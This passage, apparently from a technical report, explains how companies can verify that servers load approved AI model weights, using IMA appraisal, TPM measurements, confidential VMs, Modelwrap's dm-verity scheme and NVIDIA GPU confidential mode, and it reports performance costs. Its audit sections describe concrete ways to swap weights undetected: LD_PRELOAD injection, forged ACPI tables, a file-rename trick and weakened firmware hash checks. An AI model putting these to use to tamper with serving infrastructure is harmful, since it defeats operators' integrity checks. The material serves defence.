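On a Linux server, the kernel is well placed to refuse. A program that wants to read a file has to ask the kernel to open it, and the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check the file at that moment. IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* distinguishes *measurement*, which resembles measured boot, from *appraisal*, which resembles secure boot:

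| Mechanism | Covers | What happens to an unapproved item | Needs a TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured boot | Firmware, bootloader, kernel | It runs, and the TPM keeps a record | Yes |
| Secure boot | Firmware, bootloader, kernel | The firmware refuses to run it | No |
| IMA measurement | Files that programs open or run | It opens, and the TPM keeps a record | Yes |
| IMA appraisal | Files that programs open or run | The kernel denies access | No |

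Appraisal comes closest to what Banerjee describes, and it works without a TPM. A company would sign each weight file on a separate machine and give the server only the public key. If an intruder overwrote the file, the signature would no longer match and the loading program would get a "permission denied" error.

The sample IMA policy in Red Hat's *Extending, customizing, and troubleshooting kernel integrity subsystem* checks signatures when the server runs a program. Servers read weight files but don't run them, so that policy would not stop a malicious model. The company needs a rule that covers reading, and the rule should require a signature. IMA can check plain hashes instead, but it may then update the stored hash whenever someone changes the file, and an intruder's version would pass.

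IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* describes other ways to lose the protection. An administrator can start the kernel in a mode that only logs failures, or with appraisal off. Another setting exempts files that a program opens with direct I/O, a faster way to read large files that might appeal to someone trying to shorten start-up times. IMA also can't appraise weights that a program streams from cloud storage straight into memory, because the program opens no local file. And because IMA ignores file names during appraisal, an intruder could rename an older model with a valid signature to match the current one and have the server load it. The loading program has to check the manifest and version number as well to catch that.

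Appraisal, the kernel's check of the weight file, stops an intruder who replaces that file. If the intruder restarts the server with appraisal off, measured boot can record the changed settings, and the TPM would then withhold the key that the server needs to reach users. With secure boot underneath, the whole arrangement can fairly be said to enforce the check, although software performs it and the TPM only responds to its removal. The arrangement still fails against an intruder who takes over the running kernel or alters the weights in memory after the kernel has checked the file.

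### The missing reference values

These checks work only if the company knows what the registers should contain. Unmitigated Risk argues that operators usually don't, because no public database of good values has ever existed. The number of possible values grows quickly. With three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three versions of the temporary files used at start-up, one type of server has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations, and five such types have 360. Some machines also measure their components in a different order from one start to the next, which changes the result even when the software is identical. Manufacturers could publish the expected values in existing standard formats, but most don't.

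Verifiers commonly check the event log instead of relying on the final register values alone. The verifier confirms that the log matches the registers, then evaluates each entry separately. When a firmware update changes a few entries, the rest of the policy stays the same. According to Unmitigated Risk, the attestation services of Google, Microsoft and Intel work roughly this way. However, some manufacturers record log data in undocumented formats, and the hash may not cover the text that describes an entry, in which case an intruder could alter the description without causing a mismatch.

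Many operators also record the values from a machine they believe to be clean and treat them as correct. In *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, recommends this for medical devices already in use, with the values captured once, "in a known-good state". The method is practical, but if an attacker has already altered the firmware, the altered version becomes the reference.

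Building the whole machine image from source gives better evidence. The forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* describes the Nix Attestable AMI Builder, which builds AWS machine images that can be reproduced bit for bit. Two teams could build the image separately and compare the expected measurements, much as they could repeat a model conversion.

An AI company is in a better position than most operators because it can buy thousands of identical servers, install the same image on all of them and limit the number of kernels in use. It also has reference hashes for its weights, because it approved them. According to Trzupek, there is still no standard format for such values, but a company that runs its own verifier can use its signed manifests. It should give the weights their own register. If 20 approved models shared registers with the boot software,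 the 72 combinations would become 1,440, whereas a separate register adds only 20 values to the list. Firmware remains the hardest part, because the company didn't write it and may have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what it should contain.

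## Confidential virtual machines and the check on weights as they load

Banerjee's third claim is that confidential computing could also force the comparison with the reference hash. The main building block of confidential computing is the *confidential virtual machine*. The processor takes the virtual machine's first measurement, and the hypervisor can't read the machine's memory or change it undetected, so a company no longer has to trust whoever operates the host. But the processor finishes measuring before the server has read the weights, so the company has to add the check on the weights itself.

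### How the processor measures a machine as it starts

The main designs for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both protect an entire virtual machine, so a company can run its usual operating system and serving code inside it with few changes.

SEV-SNP relies on a small security processor inside the AMD chip. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the servers that run AI features on WhatsApp messages, gives enough detail to follow a start:

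1. The hypervisor puts the machine's starting contents into memory.
2. The security processor hashes the pages of memory that hold them, along with some information about each page. The result is the *launch measurement*. In Meta's system it covers the boot firmware, the kernel, a small filesystem that the kernel needs during start-up, and the *kernel command line*, a short line of settings that the kernel reads as it starts.
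3. The machine begins to run. The chip encrypts its private memory with a key that the security processor generated for this machine alone. The hypervisor never receives the key.
4. When a user's device or another server connects, the security processor signs a report. It contains the launch measurement, the versions of the chip's own firmware and a short field that the machine can fill in itself.

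Meta's machines fill that field with the hash of a public key and the hash of a bundle that includes the verifier's nonce. The public key ties the report to the encrypted connection, as the server's certificate did in BlindLlama.

In TDX, Intel-signed software called the TDX module does much of this work. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the module runs in an isolated range of memory and creates and manages the protected machines. It records each machine's initial contents in a register called MRTD, which software inside the machine can read but not change.

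TDX also gives each machine four registers that software can extend while the machine runs, much like a TPM's PCRs. According to Linux kernel documentation, each holds a 48-byte SHA-384 hash. Enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes how the machine can request a report containing all five registers, which the server then turns into a signed quote for a remote verifier.

SEV-SNP has no such registers. A company that wants them can run a virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the kernel. The hypervisor can't alter the memory that holds the virtual TPM's registers, so whoever controls the hypervisor can no longer forge them.

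### What the host's operator can still do

Encryption alone would not stop every kind of tampering. A hypervisor that can't read a page of memory could still save an encrypted copy and put it back later, perhaps restoring an old list of approved models. It could also swap two pages. AMD addresses this with the *reverse map table*, which enforces a one-to-one match between pages of physical memory and addresses inside virtual machines (Linux kernel documentation, *AMD Memory Encryption*). The processor consults the table and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to a protected machine. The encryption also depends on the physical address, so a block of data moved elsewhere decrypts to nonsense.

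Intel gets a similar result by combining access control, memory encryption and the TDX module, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2024). Intel notes that the attestation report also shows whether the machine was created with debugging enabled. A verifier should reject a machine with debugging enabled, because debugging can give the host access to its memory.

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, set out which attacks these designs address in a system for running protected workloads on rented clusters. Slides that Singh presented for AMD list much the same limits for SEV-SNP. For a company worried about weight swaps, the position is roughly this:

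| Action by the host | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads the machine's memory | The host gets encrypted data |
| Alters, moves or restores pages of memory | The processor blocks or detects the change |
| Starts the machine with a different kernel | The machine runs, but its launch measurement changes |
| Replaces the weights on the disk | The launch measurement stays the same |
| Stops the machine or cuts its network connection | Nothing prevents this |
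| Watches timing and patterns of memory access | Some information can leak |

These protections can have flaws. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes an attack on the reverse map table that worked on every AMD processor generation with SEV-SNP. Neither design protects against attackers who can physically probe the hardware.

The company that owns a cloud data centre usually also runs the hypervisor. Because of the physical limit, Asad and colleagues trust that company not to attack the chips by hand, but they don't trust it as operator of the hypervisor. This division of trust is odd but useful, because far more people can reach a hypervisor over the network than can open a server and attach probes to its memory.

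Confidential virtual machines improve most on a TPM when an AI company runs its own servers. A physical TPM records what the host loaded, but an administrator with full control of the host can change a program's memory afterwards without changing any of the TPM's registers. The administrator can't do this to a program inside a confidential virtual machine if the processor's protections hold.

The people who write and approve the software inside the machine can still tamper with the weights. If the approved image lets engineers log in remotely, a dishonest engineer can log in and replace the weights without changing the launch measurement. A bug in the serving code could give an outsider the same access. Meta has removed the network interfaces and other non-essential services from its image and passes traffic through a few controlled channels instead.

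### Why the launch measurement misses the weights

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from confidential virtual machines, describes the central difficulty. The processor measures what is in memory at launch, but the serving program reads the weights from disk only after the operating system has started. An intruder who controls the host also controls that disk. They could replace every weight, and the next report would still contain the same launch measurement and a valid signature.

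The company could avoid this by putting the weights into the machine's image. It would then need a separate image for every version of every model, as with AWS's attestable images. Tinfoil preferred to keep one image for the operating system and serving code and attach different models to it.

Another option is to check a signature on the weight files just before loading them, but this gives limited protection when the host supplies the disk. A malicious hypervisor could supply the approved bytes while the signature program reads the file, then different bytes when the serving program reads it. The kernel's IMA appraisal, which checks a file when a program opens it, has the same problem if the program later reads from the disk again.

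A better approach is to include in the launch measurement both the expected hash of the weights and the code that refuses to load weights with any other hash. The measurement then commits the machine to particular weights before it reads them.

### Modelwrap: checking every block as the server reads it

Tinfoil built a tool called Modelwrap on this principle. It relies on *dm-verity*, a Linux kernel feature that checks each block of a disk as it is read. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system software since 2013, so the component is well tested, though the use for model weights is newer. The process runs as follows:

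1. Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face and checks the files against the site's checksums.
2. It packs the files into a read-only disk image. It always arranges them in the same way, so that other people can build an identical image.
3. A standard tool computes a tree of hashes over the image and outputs a single *root hash* of 32 bytes.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.
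5. The virtual machine starts, and its kernel sets up dm-verity with that root hash.
6. When the serving program reads the weights, dm-verity checks each block. If a block matches, the program receives it. If not, the program gets a read error.
7. Before sending a request, the user's software compares the machine's launch measurement with the published value.

If an intruder overwrites part of the weights, the affected blocks no longer match their hashes, and the server can't finish loading the model. If the intruder replaces the whole disk and computes a new tree for it, the new root hash differs from the one on the command line, and loading fails again. The intruder could also change the command line or remove dm-verity from the kernel. The server would then load the malicious weights, but its launch measurement would be different.

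dm-verity enforces whatever root hash it receives, including one supplied by an intruder. The protection is complete only if something outside the machine compares the launch measurement with an approved value and withholds requests when the two differ.

Tinfoil has since made the link slightly less direct. Its documentation now describes a configuration file that lists the root hash along with the serving software and other settings. The command line contains the hash of this file. As the machine starts, measured code checks the file against that hash and then uses the root hash inside it. A change to the weights still changes the launch measurement, because it changes the file and therefore the hash on the command line. The arrangement also covers other settings that could affect the model's answers.

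With an open model, anyone can repeat the first three steps and confirm that the root hash belongs to the published weights. An AI company with secret weights would perform those steps itself and publish only the root hash. Its users could confirm that they were getting the same model from day to day, but they would have to trust the company about which model it was. The company can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to a machine whose report passes.

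### A Merkle tree over 554 gigabytes

The tree of hashes, called a *Merkle tree*, lets the kernel check any one block without reading the rest of the file. The largest model that Tinfoil tested, Kimi K2, takes up 554 gigabytes.

dm-verity divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fill a block of the same size. The tool packs the hashes into these tree blocks, then hashes the tree blocks and packs those hashes into further blocks, until only one block remains:

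| Layer | Calculation | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model data | 554,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 | 135,253,907 |
| Tree, level 1 | 135,253,907 ÷ 128 | 1,056,672 |
| Tree, level 2 | 1,056,672 ÷ 128 | 8,256 |
| Tree, level 3 | 8,256 ÷ 128 | 65 |
| Tree, level 4 | 65 ÷ 128 | 1 |

Each result is rounded up because a partly filled block still takes up a whole block. The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4.

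The four levels contain 1,064,994 blocks, or about 4.4 gigabytes. That is roughly 0.8% of the model's size, which matches Tinfoil's measurement. The percentage barely changes with model size, because level 1 always needs one block for every 128 blocks of data and the higher levels add very little.

To check a block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the block's entry at level 1. It then hashes that level 1 block and compares the result with the entry at level 2, and so on up to the root. This takes five hashes over 20 kilobytes in total, whereas a single hash of the whole file would require reading all 554 gigabytes first. The kernel also records which tree blocks it has already checked. A program that reads the weights in order needs a new level 1 block only once every 128 blocks, so the average is barely more than one hash per block.

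The tree can sit on the same untrusted disk as the weights. If an intruder edits a weight block and corrects its entry at level 1, the level 1 block no longer matches level 2. Correcting every level would change the root, which the launch measurement protects.

### What the checking costs

The company has to build the image and tree once for each model version. Tinfoil reports that this takes 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte model, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2. The rate for the two large models is around 700 megabytes per second, so the time grows roughly in proportion to size. These times are negligible for a company that spends weeks testing a model before release.

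The delay at each start matters more. On a fast disk, with none of the weights already in memory, loading took about 80% longer with verification than without. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity does no further checks and the model answers at full speed. This figure comes from Tinfoil's test of its own product, and nobody appears to have published an independent test on models of this size.

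Companies that start extra servers during a burst of requests would notice the delay. Tinfoil says that improvements in version 6.19 of the Linux kernel speed up such reads by roughly 35%. If that means 35% more data per second, the 180 seconds would fall to about 133. The slowdown applies only to reading the files, which is one part of the start-up time that Yuan and colleagues measured.

### Trusted Model Environment: hashing the weights once at start-up

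A simpler method is to have the serving code hash the weights after launch and report the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a research prototype that works this way. The prototype lets several parties ask a model about one another's private documents without seeing them, so each party needs evidence of which model handled its data.

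1. The virtual machine starts under TDX, and its report lets the parties check that it is running the expected code.
2. That code computes one SHA-256 hash over all the weights, including any adapter.
3. It signs the hash together with a nonce from the verifier.
4. For each answer, it signs a further statement that links the model's hash to the system prompt, the inputs and the output.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and nonces, and compares the model's hash with the value it expects.

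A party can keep the signed statement from step 4 as evidence that a particular answer came from a particular model under a particular system prompt. Modelwrap does not provide this evidence. An altered prompt like Grok's would produce a different hash, which a verifier could detect if it knew which prompt to expect.

Requesting a hardware signature for every answer would be slow, so the prototype creates its own signing key inside protected memory and has the hardware certify that key once. In the document-question test, hardware signatures and the associated hashing added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the running time. With the prototype's own key, the added time fell to at most 0.005%.

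Hashing the weights took much longer, though it happens only once per start. Duddu and He measured 58 to 65 seconds for three models with seven to nine billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a nine-billion-weight model is about 18 gigabytes, which suggests a speed of less than 300 megabytes per second. At that speed, hashing Kimi K2 would take more than half an hour, far longer than even the largest models normally take to start.

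A production system could measure the weights faster than this prototype, whose measuring code is written in Python. A single SHA-256 hash has to process the data in order, so extra processor cores don't speed it up. Hashing each file separately lets the cores share the work, and a model signed with OMS already has a manifest of separate hashes to compare against.

With Modelwrap, a server that has the approved root hash can't load malicious weights. In the prototype, the server loads them, hashes them and signs a truthful report, so the verifier has to notice the mismatch and refuse the server. But start-up hashing makes it easier to manage many models, because the launch measurement stays the same when the company changes the weights. The company needs one approved measurement for the serving image and a separate list of approved model hashes.

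On a TDX machine, the serving code could also extend one of the four runtime measurement registers with the hash of the weights, and the processor's own report would then reflect that hash. On SEV-SNP, the code could put the hash in the report field that the virtual machine fills in.

When the weights are hashed at start-up, the host could supply one set of bytes from the disk for the check and another to the serving program. To prevent this, the code should copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and load the model from it. Duddu and He take this precaution with the parties' private inputs. The hash still covers the weights only as they were at start-up, and the prototype reuses it for every later answer without rehashing them, so it would not reveal changes made afterwards from inside the machine. Modelwrap doesn't recheck weights in memory either. Both systems also depend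 on the GPU, which needs its own protection once the weights reach it.

### A version that refuses and reports

Meta combines parts of both approaches. Its measured image contains a program that checks each model's hash before loading it, and Meta says that models, prompts and other files load only after they pass. The server then adds the results to the report it sends to whoever connects, so a verifier can see which model the server has.

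The approved hashes come from a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, which signs each entry. Meta's machines reject expired entries. Approvals for models last for months, but Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn files every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after a day. This addresses the rollback and freeze attacks described earlier, because a host that keeps sending an old list could hide a withdrawal for about a day at most.

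Expiry dates work only if the machine's clock is right, and a virtual machine normally gets the time from the hypervisor. A malicious host could set the clock back and make an expired approval look current. SEV-SNP offers a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor can't influence. Meta's machines get an authenticated time from the network when they start, then use the counter to keep time.

### Inputs that nobody measured

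A launch measurement covers only what its designers included, and an intruder could supply anything else the machine reads. An audit of Meta's system showed how easily engineers can overlook such inputs. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) examined the system for the security firm Trail of Bits before its release. They had full access to the source code and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta engineer. They found 28 problems, eight of high severity.

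One flaw involved a disk of settings that the host passed to each virtual machine. The launch measurement did not cover this disk. One file on it set *environment variables*, which are settings that Linux gives a program when it starts. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load extra code into the program. A dishonest engineer could have put malicious code on the disk, disguised as an expected data file, and used LD_PRELOAD to run it with full privileges. The machine's report would still have passed. The auditors were mainly concerned with stolen messages, but such code could also load different weights and report the approved hash.

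Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This excludes the slash, which an intruder would need to write the full path to a malicious file.

Another gap involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies them to a virtual machine, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. When the auditors started a virtual machine with a table they had written for a fake device, the table's program wrote a marker value to a memory address they had chosen. Memory encryption didn't prevent this because the machine's own operating system wrote the value. The launch measurement didn't change because the tables were not part of the initial memory.

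AMD recommended recording the tables in a virtual TPM that runs inside the protected machine. Meta instead replaced its boot firmware with a modified version of an open-source program from Google. The launch measurement now includes the expected hash of the tables, and the firmware checks the tables that the hypervisor supplies against that hash. Modelwrap applies the same method to weights, which are much larger than the tables.

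The auditors found that the program that verified the model files could fail without stopping the main service, so a server might have started with unverified weights. Meta made the service depend on the check, and the auditors confirmed that a failed check now prevents it from starting. Trail of Bits says in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that deliberately feeding the system bad inputs would have revealed many of the problems. A company could test its own servers by changing one byte of a weight file and confirming that the model doesn't load.

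The other fault was in how Meta hashed a folder of weights. Its software hashed each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name and hashed the resulting list, but left out the names. Suppose a folder contains malicious weights in a file named "backup", which the server ignores, and approved weights in a file named "model". An intruder renames "model" to "spare" and then "backup" to "model". The contents stay in the same order, so the folder's hash is unchanged, but the server now loads the malicious weights.

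This attack requires someone to get the malicious file into the approved folder, where a reviewer could notice it. Hess and colleagues rated the problem low in severity and listed it as unresolved at the end of their review. Meta replied that the files contain no code that the server would run, and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible. The first argument applies to an intruder who wants to take over the machine, but an attacker can swap weights without running any code. The OMS manifest avoids the problem by pairing each hash with a file path, and Modelwrap avoids it because its tree covers the whole disk image, including file names.

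Measuring a component also achieves little if nobody knows what it contains. During the audit, Meta's boot firmware was a file that engineers compiled by hand and kept in internal storage. Among other things, it compared the kernel's 32-byte hash with the approved one. The auditors described how one engineer could substitute firmware that compared only the first 4 bytes and have it approved as part of a routine update. Tests would show nothing unusual. The engineer could later use an ordinary computer to find a malicious start-up file whose hash began with the same 4 bytes, which takes about four billion attempts. The firmware would accept that file, and every measurement would match its approved value.

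Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks where each component comes from, which makes such a substitution harder to hide inside the company. When the auditors finished in August 2025, outsiders still could not rebuild the images from source and compare the results.

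## Extending protection to the GPU, and what it costs

Modelwrap and Meta's loading program check the weights as they enter a confidential virtual machine. But a GPU does the model's arithmetic, so the weights have to leave the virtual machine's protected memory, cross a PCIe connection and stay in the GPU's memory while the model runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that on an ordinary server the host's administrators can read and change GPU memory directly. An intruder with the same access could overwrite the weights there after every check on the processor's side had passed.

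The host also controls which device the virtual machine gets. It could connect a GPU with altered firmware, or a program that imitates a GPU. NVIDIA addresses both problems with a *confidential computing mode*, which it introduced in the Hopper-generation H100 and kept in the newer Blackwell generation. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

### How the weights reach the GPU

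When the GPU starts, several small processors inside it load their firmware in sequence, and each piece needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. Some of this firmware comes from the *driver*, the NVIDIA software that controls the GPU from inside the virtual machine. That firmware passes through memory the host can reach, so the GPU checks the signature after the firmware arrives.

The driver and the GPU then agree on a secret number through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which prevents an eavesdropper who sees every message from working it out. They derive separate keys from this number for different purposes and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys for the H100.

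The GPU's firmware also sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing to it. Inside the region, the GPU's cores work on unencrypted data. Once a core has used the region, the hardware blocks it from accessing any memory outside. The copy engines can move data in and out, but they encrypt whatever they take out.

The weights still need a route into the region, because the processor doesn't let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory. Both sides therefore use a *staging buffer*, a stretch of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all reach. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA protects data there:

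1. The driver encrypts a block of data in private memory and computes an *authentication tag*, a short value that depends on the key, the encrypted data and a message counter.
2. It puts the encrypted block and the tag in the staging buffer.
3. The GPU fetches both over PCIe.
4. The GPU computes the tag again, using its own copy of the key and its own counter. If the two tags differ, the transfer fails with an error.
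5. If they match, the decrypted data goes into the protected region.

The host can change the encrypted block, but it can't compute a valid tag for the changed version without the key. The counter prevents the host from reusing an old block. Suppose the host saves message 41, which contains part of an older model, and sends it again when message 58 is due. The GPU computes the tag with 58, gets a value that doesn't match the message's tag, and rejects the message.

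### The GPU's attestation report

The virtual machine also needs evidence that it is connected to a genuine GPU. Each GPU has a unique secret key, fixed in the chip during manufacture, and an NVIDIA certificate for the matching public key. The GPU combines its secret key with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports.

A verifier checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any are revoked. It then checks the report's signature, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. Many server manufacturers don't publish such values for a TPM's registers, so verifying a GPU takes a company less work.

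In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. The attestation software normally does this after the report passes, but users can also do it manually, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). A company should therefore put the program that checks the report into the measured image and give nobody a way to skip the check.

The report's 64 measurement records contain hashes of firmware and configuration, and none covers the model's weights. NVIDIA publishes the expected values with its software releases, long before it could know which model a customer will load. The check also typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Two GPUs with the same firmware and settings would therefore produce the same measurements even if one later received a malicious model.

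### From approved weights to the GPU's answer

A company can still establish which weights the GPU uses, but it has to combine evidence from the processor, the GPU and its own software. Each conclusion depends on the ones above it:

| Conclusion | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine runs the approved software | The processor's launch measurement | The processor's protections hold, and the measurement covers every input that matters |
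| That software has the approved weights | It hashes them, or dm-verity checks each block | The check has no flaws, and the software sends the GPU the same bytes it checked |
| The GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware | The GPU's signed report | NVIDIA's signing keys are safe, and the firmware has no exploitable flaw |
| The weights reach that GPU unchanged | The authentication tag on each transfer | The session's keys belong to the GPU that signed the report, and the driver protects every transfer |
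| The weights stay unchanged | The firewall around the protected region | The firewall has no gaps, and no fault in the memory itself alters them |
| The GPU uses those weights to answer | The launch measurement of the serving code | The code can't load or select other weights |

The assumption about the session's keys guards against a relay attack, in which a host could connect the virtual machine to a fake GPU and forward the request for a report to a genuine GPU elsewhere. If the virtual machine fetches the report through the encrypted session, the report has to come from the device that holds the session's keys.

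In NVIDIA's reference design, described in *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, an attestation verifier evaluates the evidence from the processor, the GPU and the virtual machine's image, while software in the virtual machine fetches the model under rules that cover its hash and signature. No single hardware-signed statement establishes that a particular GPU holds particular weights. Even if the measured software adds the weights' hash to the processor's report, that hash describes the weights in the virtual machine's memory, before they were copied to the GPU.

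### IBM Research and Ohio State's analysis of the H100

A company can audit its own serving code, but much of NVIDIA's driver and firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how the system behaves. They gave one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU. To observe the closed parts, they used an altered version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which showed when NVIDIA's software encrypted or decrypted data. They then compared the results with descriptions in NVIDIA's patents.

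Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings. A program acting as a hostile host read the whole 16-megabyte address range 4 bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. With the confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations (0.02%) returned a value that was neither zero nor an error code. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain them. The scan didn't test which registers a host can change, which matters more for a weight swap.

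Gu and colleagues also found six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What the host could see or alter |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted. Message headers and queue pointers readable, and some alterable |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents encrypted. Timing may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted. One pointer readable, at low risk |
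| Automatic movement of data between processor and GPU memory | Most of it encrypted. Pointers and completion signals in the set-up channel unprotected |
| Commands to erase memory | Signed but readable. Completion signals alterable |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The most serious problem they confirmed was in the first path. The driver and the control processor exchange messages through queues in shared memory, and two pointers mark the next message to read and the next one to write. The host can't alter the contents of a message undetected, but it can change the pointers, which Gu and colleagues warn could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They found the queues by searching memory one page at a time for the table that lists the queues' addresses, which they could recognize because it begins with its own address.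 They recommended encrypting the headers and pointers too, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

In the set-up channel, a host might redirect the GPU to a list of commands that the host wrote. The GPU verifies a signature on those commands, which should stop it from running them. Gu and colleagues did not report an attack that changed a model's weights through any of the six paths.

The weights normally travel by the CUDA path, which the researchers couldn't assess. They saw CUDA software obtain encryption keys for the GPU's copy engines, but they had to infer how it protected the data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, provide some evidence from a newer chip. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from the GPU to the processor, they recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which handled 8.44 gibibytes, as expected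 if NVIDIA encrypts all bulk data in that direction. But weights move from the processor to the GPU, and counting calls can't show that the encryption has no flaws.

### Whether NVIDIA encrypts the GPU's memory

Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but Gu and colleagues say they must be unencrypted there for the GPU to use them. NVIDIA's documents show that whether the weights are encrypted there depends on the chip.

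The H100's memory is isolated from the host but not encrypted. NVIDIA relies on the memory being in the same package as the processor, where common probing tools can't easily reach the wires between them.

The documents suggest that the Blackwell B200 also leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs decrypt data on its way into the protected region. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses external memory chips, but not for the B200. Tinfoil (2026) lists the package's high-bandwidth memory among the parts that stay unencrypted.

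| Chip | GPU memory | Links between GPUs in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Fenced off, unencrypted | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Fenced off, with no encryption documented | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Fenced off, with traffic to external memory encrypted | One GPU per virtual machine in the August 2025 release |
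| Rubin, the newest generation | "Protected", with no encryption documented | Encrypted across a rack of 72 GPUs |

A working firewall blocks an intruder who controls the host's software, whether or not the memory behind it is encrypted. Encryption adds protection against someone who can attach equipment to the memory's wires.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the performance overhead of protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same machine, disks and GPUs. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field with a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is low. They assumed the protection was secure and did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes.

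Throughput, the number of *tokens* (words or word pieces) the server produces per second, fell by about 1–3% with a good configuration and 30–40% with a poor one. A company with 1,000 servers would need about 31 more to make up a 3% loss, or about 540 more to make up a 35% loss.

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed because the data there is unencrypted. The protection slows the system when the CPU sends commands to the GPU, when data moves between the two, and when GPUs exchange results.

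Protection increased the time needed to start a piece of work on the GPU from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, or by about 12. In one test, a nine-billion-weight model answered eight requests at once, and the processor sent the GPU about 185 commands at each token-generation step. An extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which reduced throughput by a third.

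Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it replayed the whole sequence. The 12-microsecond figure is a minimum. In the synthetic test, the extra time averaged about 21 microseconds per command when they were sent separately, and Asad and Grunseid measured 31 on a system set up for eight GPUs.

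The processor also has to read each new token back from the GPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode the copy makes the GPU wait. With standard software, this reduced an eight-billion-weight model's throughput by 34–39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread and made some smaller changes. A 72-billion-weight model then lost at most 0.6% of its throughput across different numbers of simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. They reported in June 2026 that the main fix was not yet standard in common serving programs, so a company that only switches on confidential mode could still see the large loss.

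When a model runs on several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over *NVLink*, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Encryption reduced NVLink's speed by 10–18%, depending on the kind of transfer. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. On four GPUs, it delivered 94% as many tokens per second as on eight.

Answer length matters more. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the same model lost 1.1% when it wrote 2,048 tokens and 14.4% when it wrote 256. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The 1–3% figure is therefore a poor guide for a company whose model mostly gives short answers.

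Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10–13% for training on eight GPUs, because the GPUs constantly exchange data during training. Their headline range excludes one run with a lower-precision number format, which took 24% longer.

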